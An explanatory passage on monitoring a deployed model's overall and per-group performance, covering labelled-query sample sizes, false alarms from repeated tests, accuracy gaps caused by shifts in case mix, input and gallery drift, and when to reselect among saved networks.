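Yang and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of both overall and per-group performance after deployment. The engineer should monitor the scores used to make the choice. This requires labelled queries, because live searches don't come with the right answers. If N's score was 0.80, about 420 independent labelled queries from N give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.75 at the 5% significance level. When N makes up 10% of the traffic, a random sample would need about 4,200 queries to include 420 from N, so sampling each group separately requires fewer labelled queries.

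Frequent checks produce false alarms. If nothing has changed, twelve monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of raising at least one. Testing at the 0.4% level reduces this to about 5% a year, but each test then needs more queries to detect the same fall.

Some scores change when the mix of cases changes, even if the model treats each case as before. Suppose a diagnostic model correctly identifies 60% of ill patients and 95% of healthy ones in both groups. If 10% of each group is ill, its accuracy is 91.5% for both. If illness in N rises to 30%, accuracy for N falls to 84.5% and a gap of seven points appears, although neither error rate has changed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that some fairness criteria stay fixed under this kind of shift while others change. Monitoring each group's error rates separately for ill and healthy patients shows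 whether the model has become less reliable for that group.

Between labelled checks, the engineer can watch for changes in the inputs, such as image brightness, the mix of cameras, or the typical distance from a query to its nearest neighbour in each group. The gallery also needs watching, because if many more people from N enrol, each query from N has more similar-looking wrong candidates, and N's Recall@1 may fall even though the network hasn't changed.

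A confirmed fall below the required score is a reason to choose again, and so is a planned change of camera, population, threshold or underlying network. A new network matters because gains on one model may not carry over to another. Marchenko and Somov found four prompts that significantly helped the originally worst group on one language model, but none of those gains held on two other models. The engineer can first score the thirty saved networks on recent labelled images, and needs to train new ones only if none meets the requirement.
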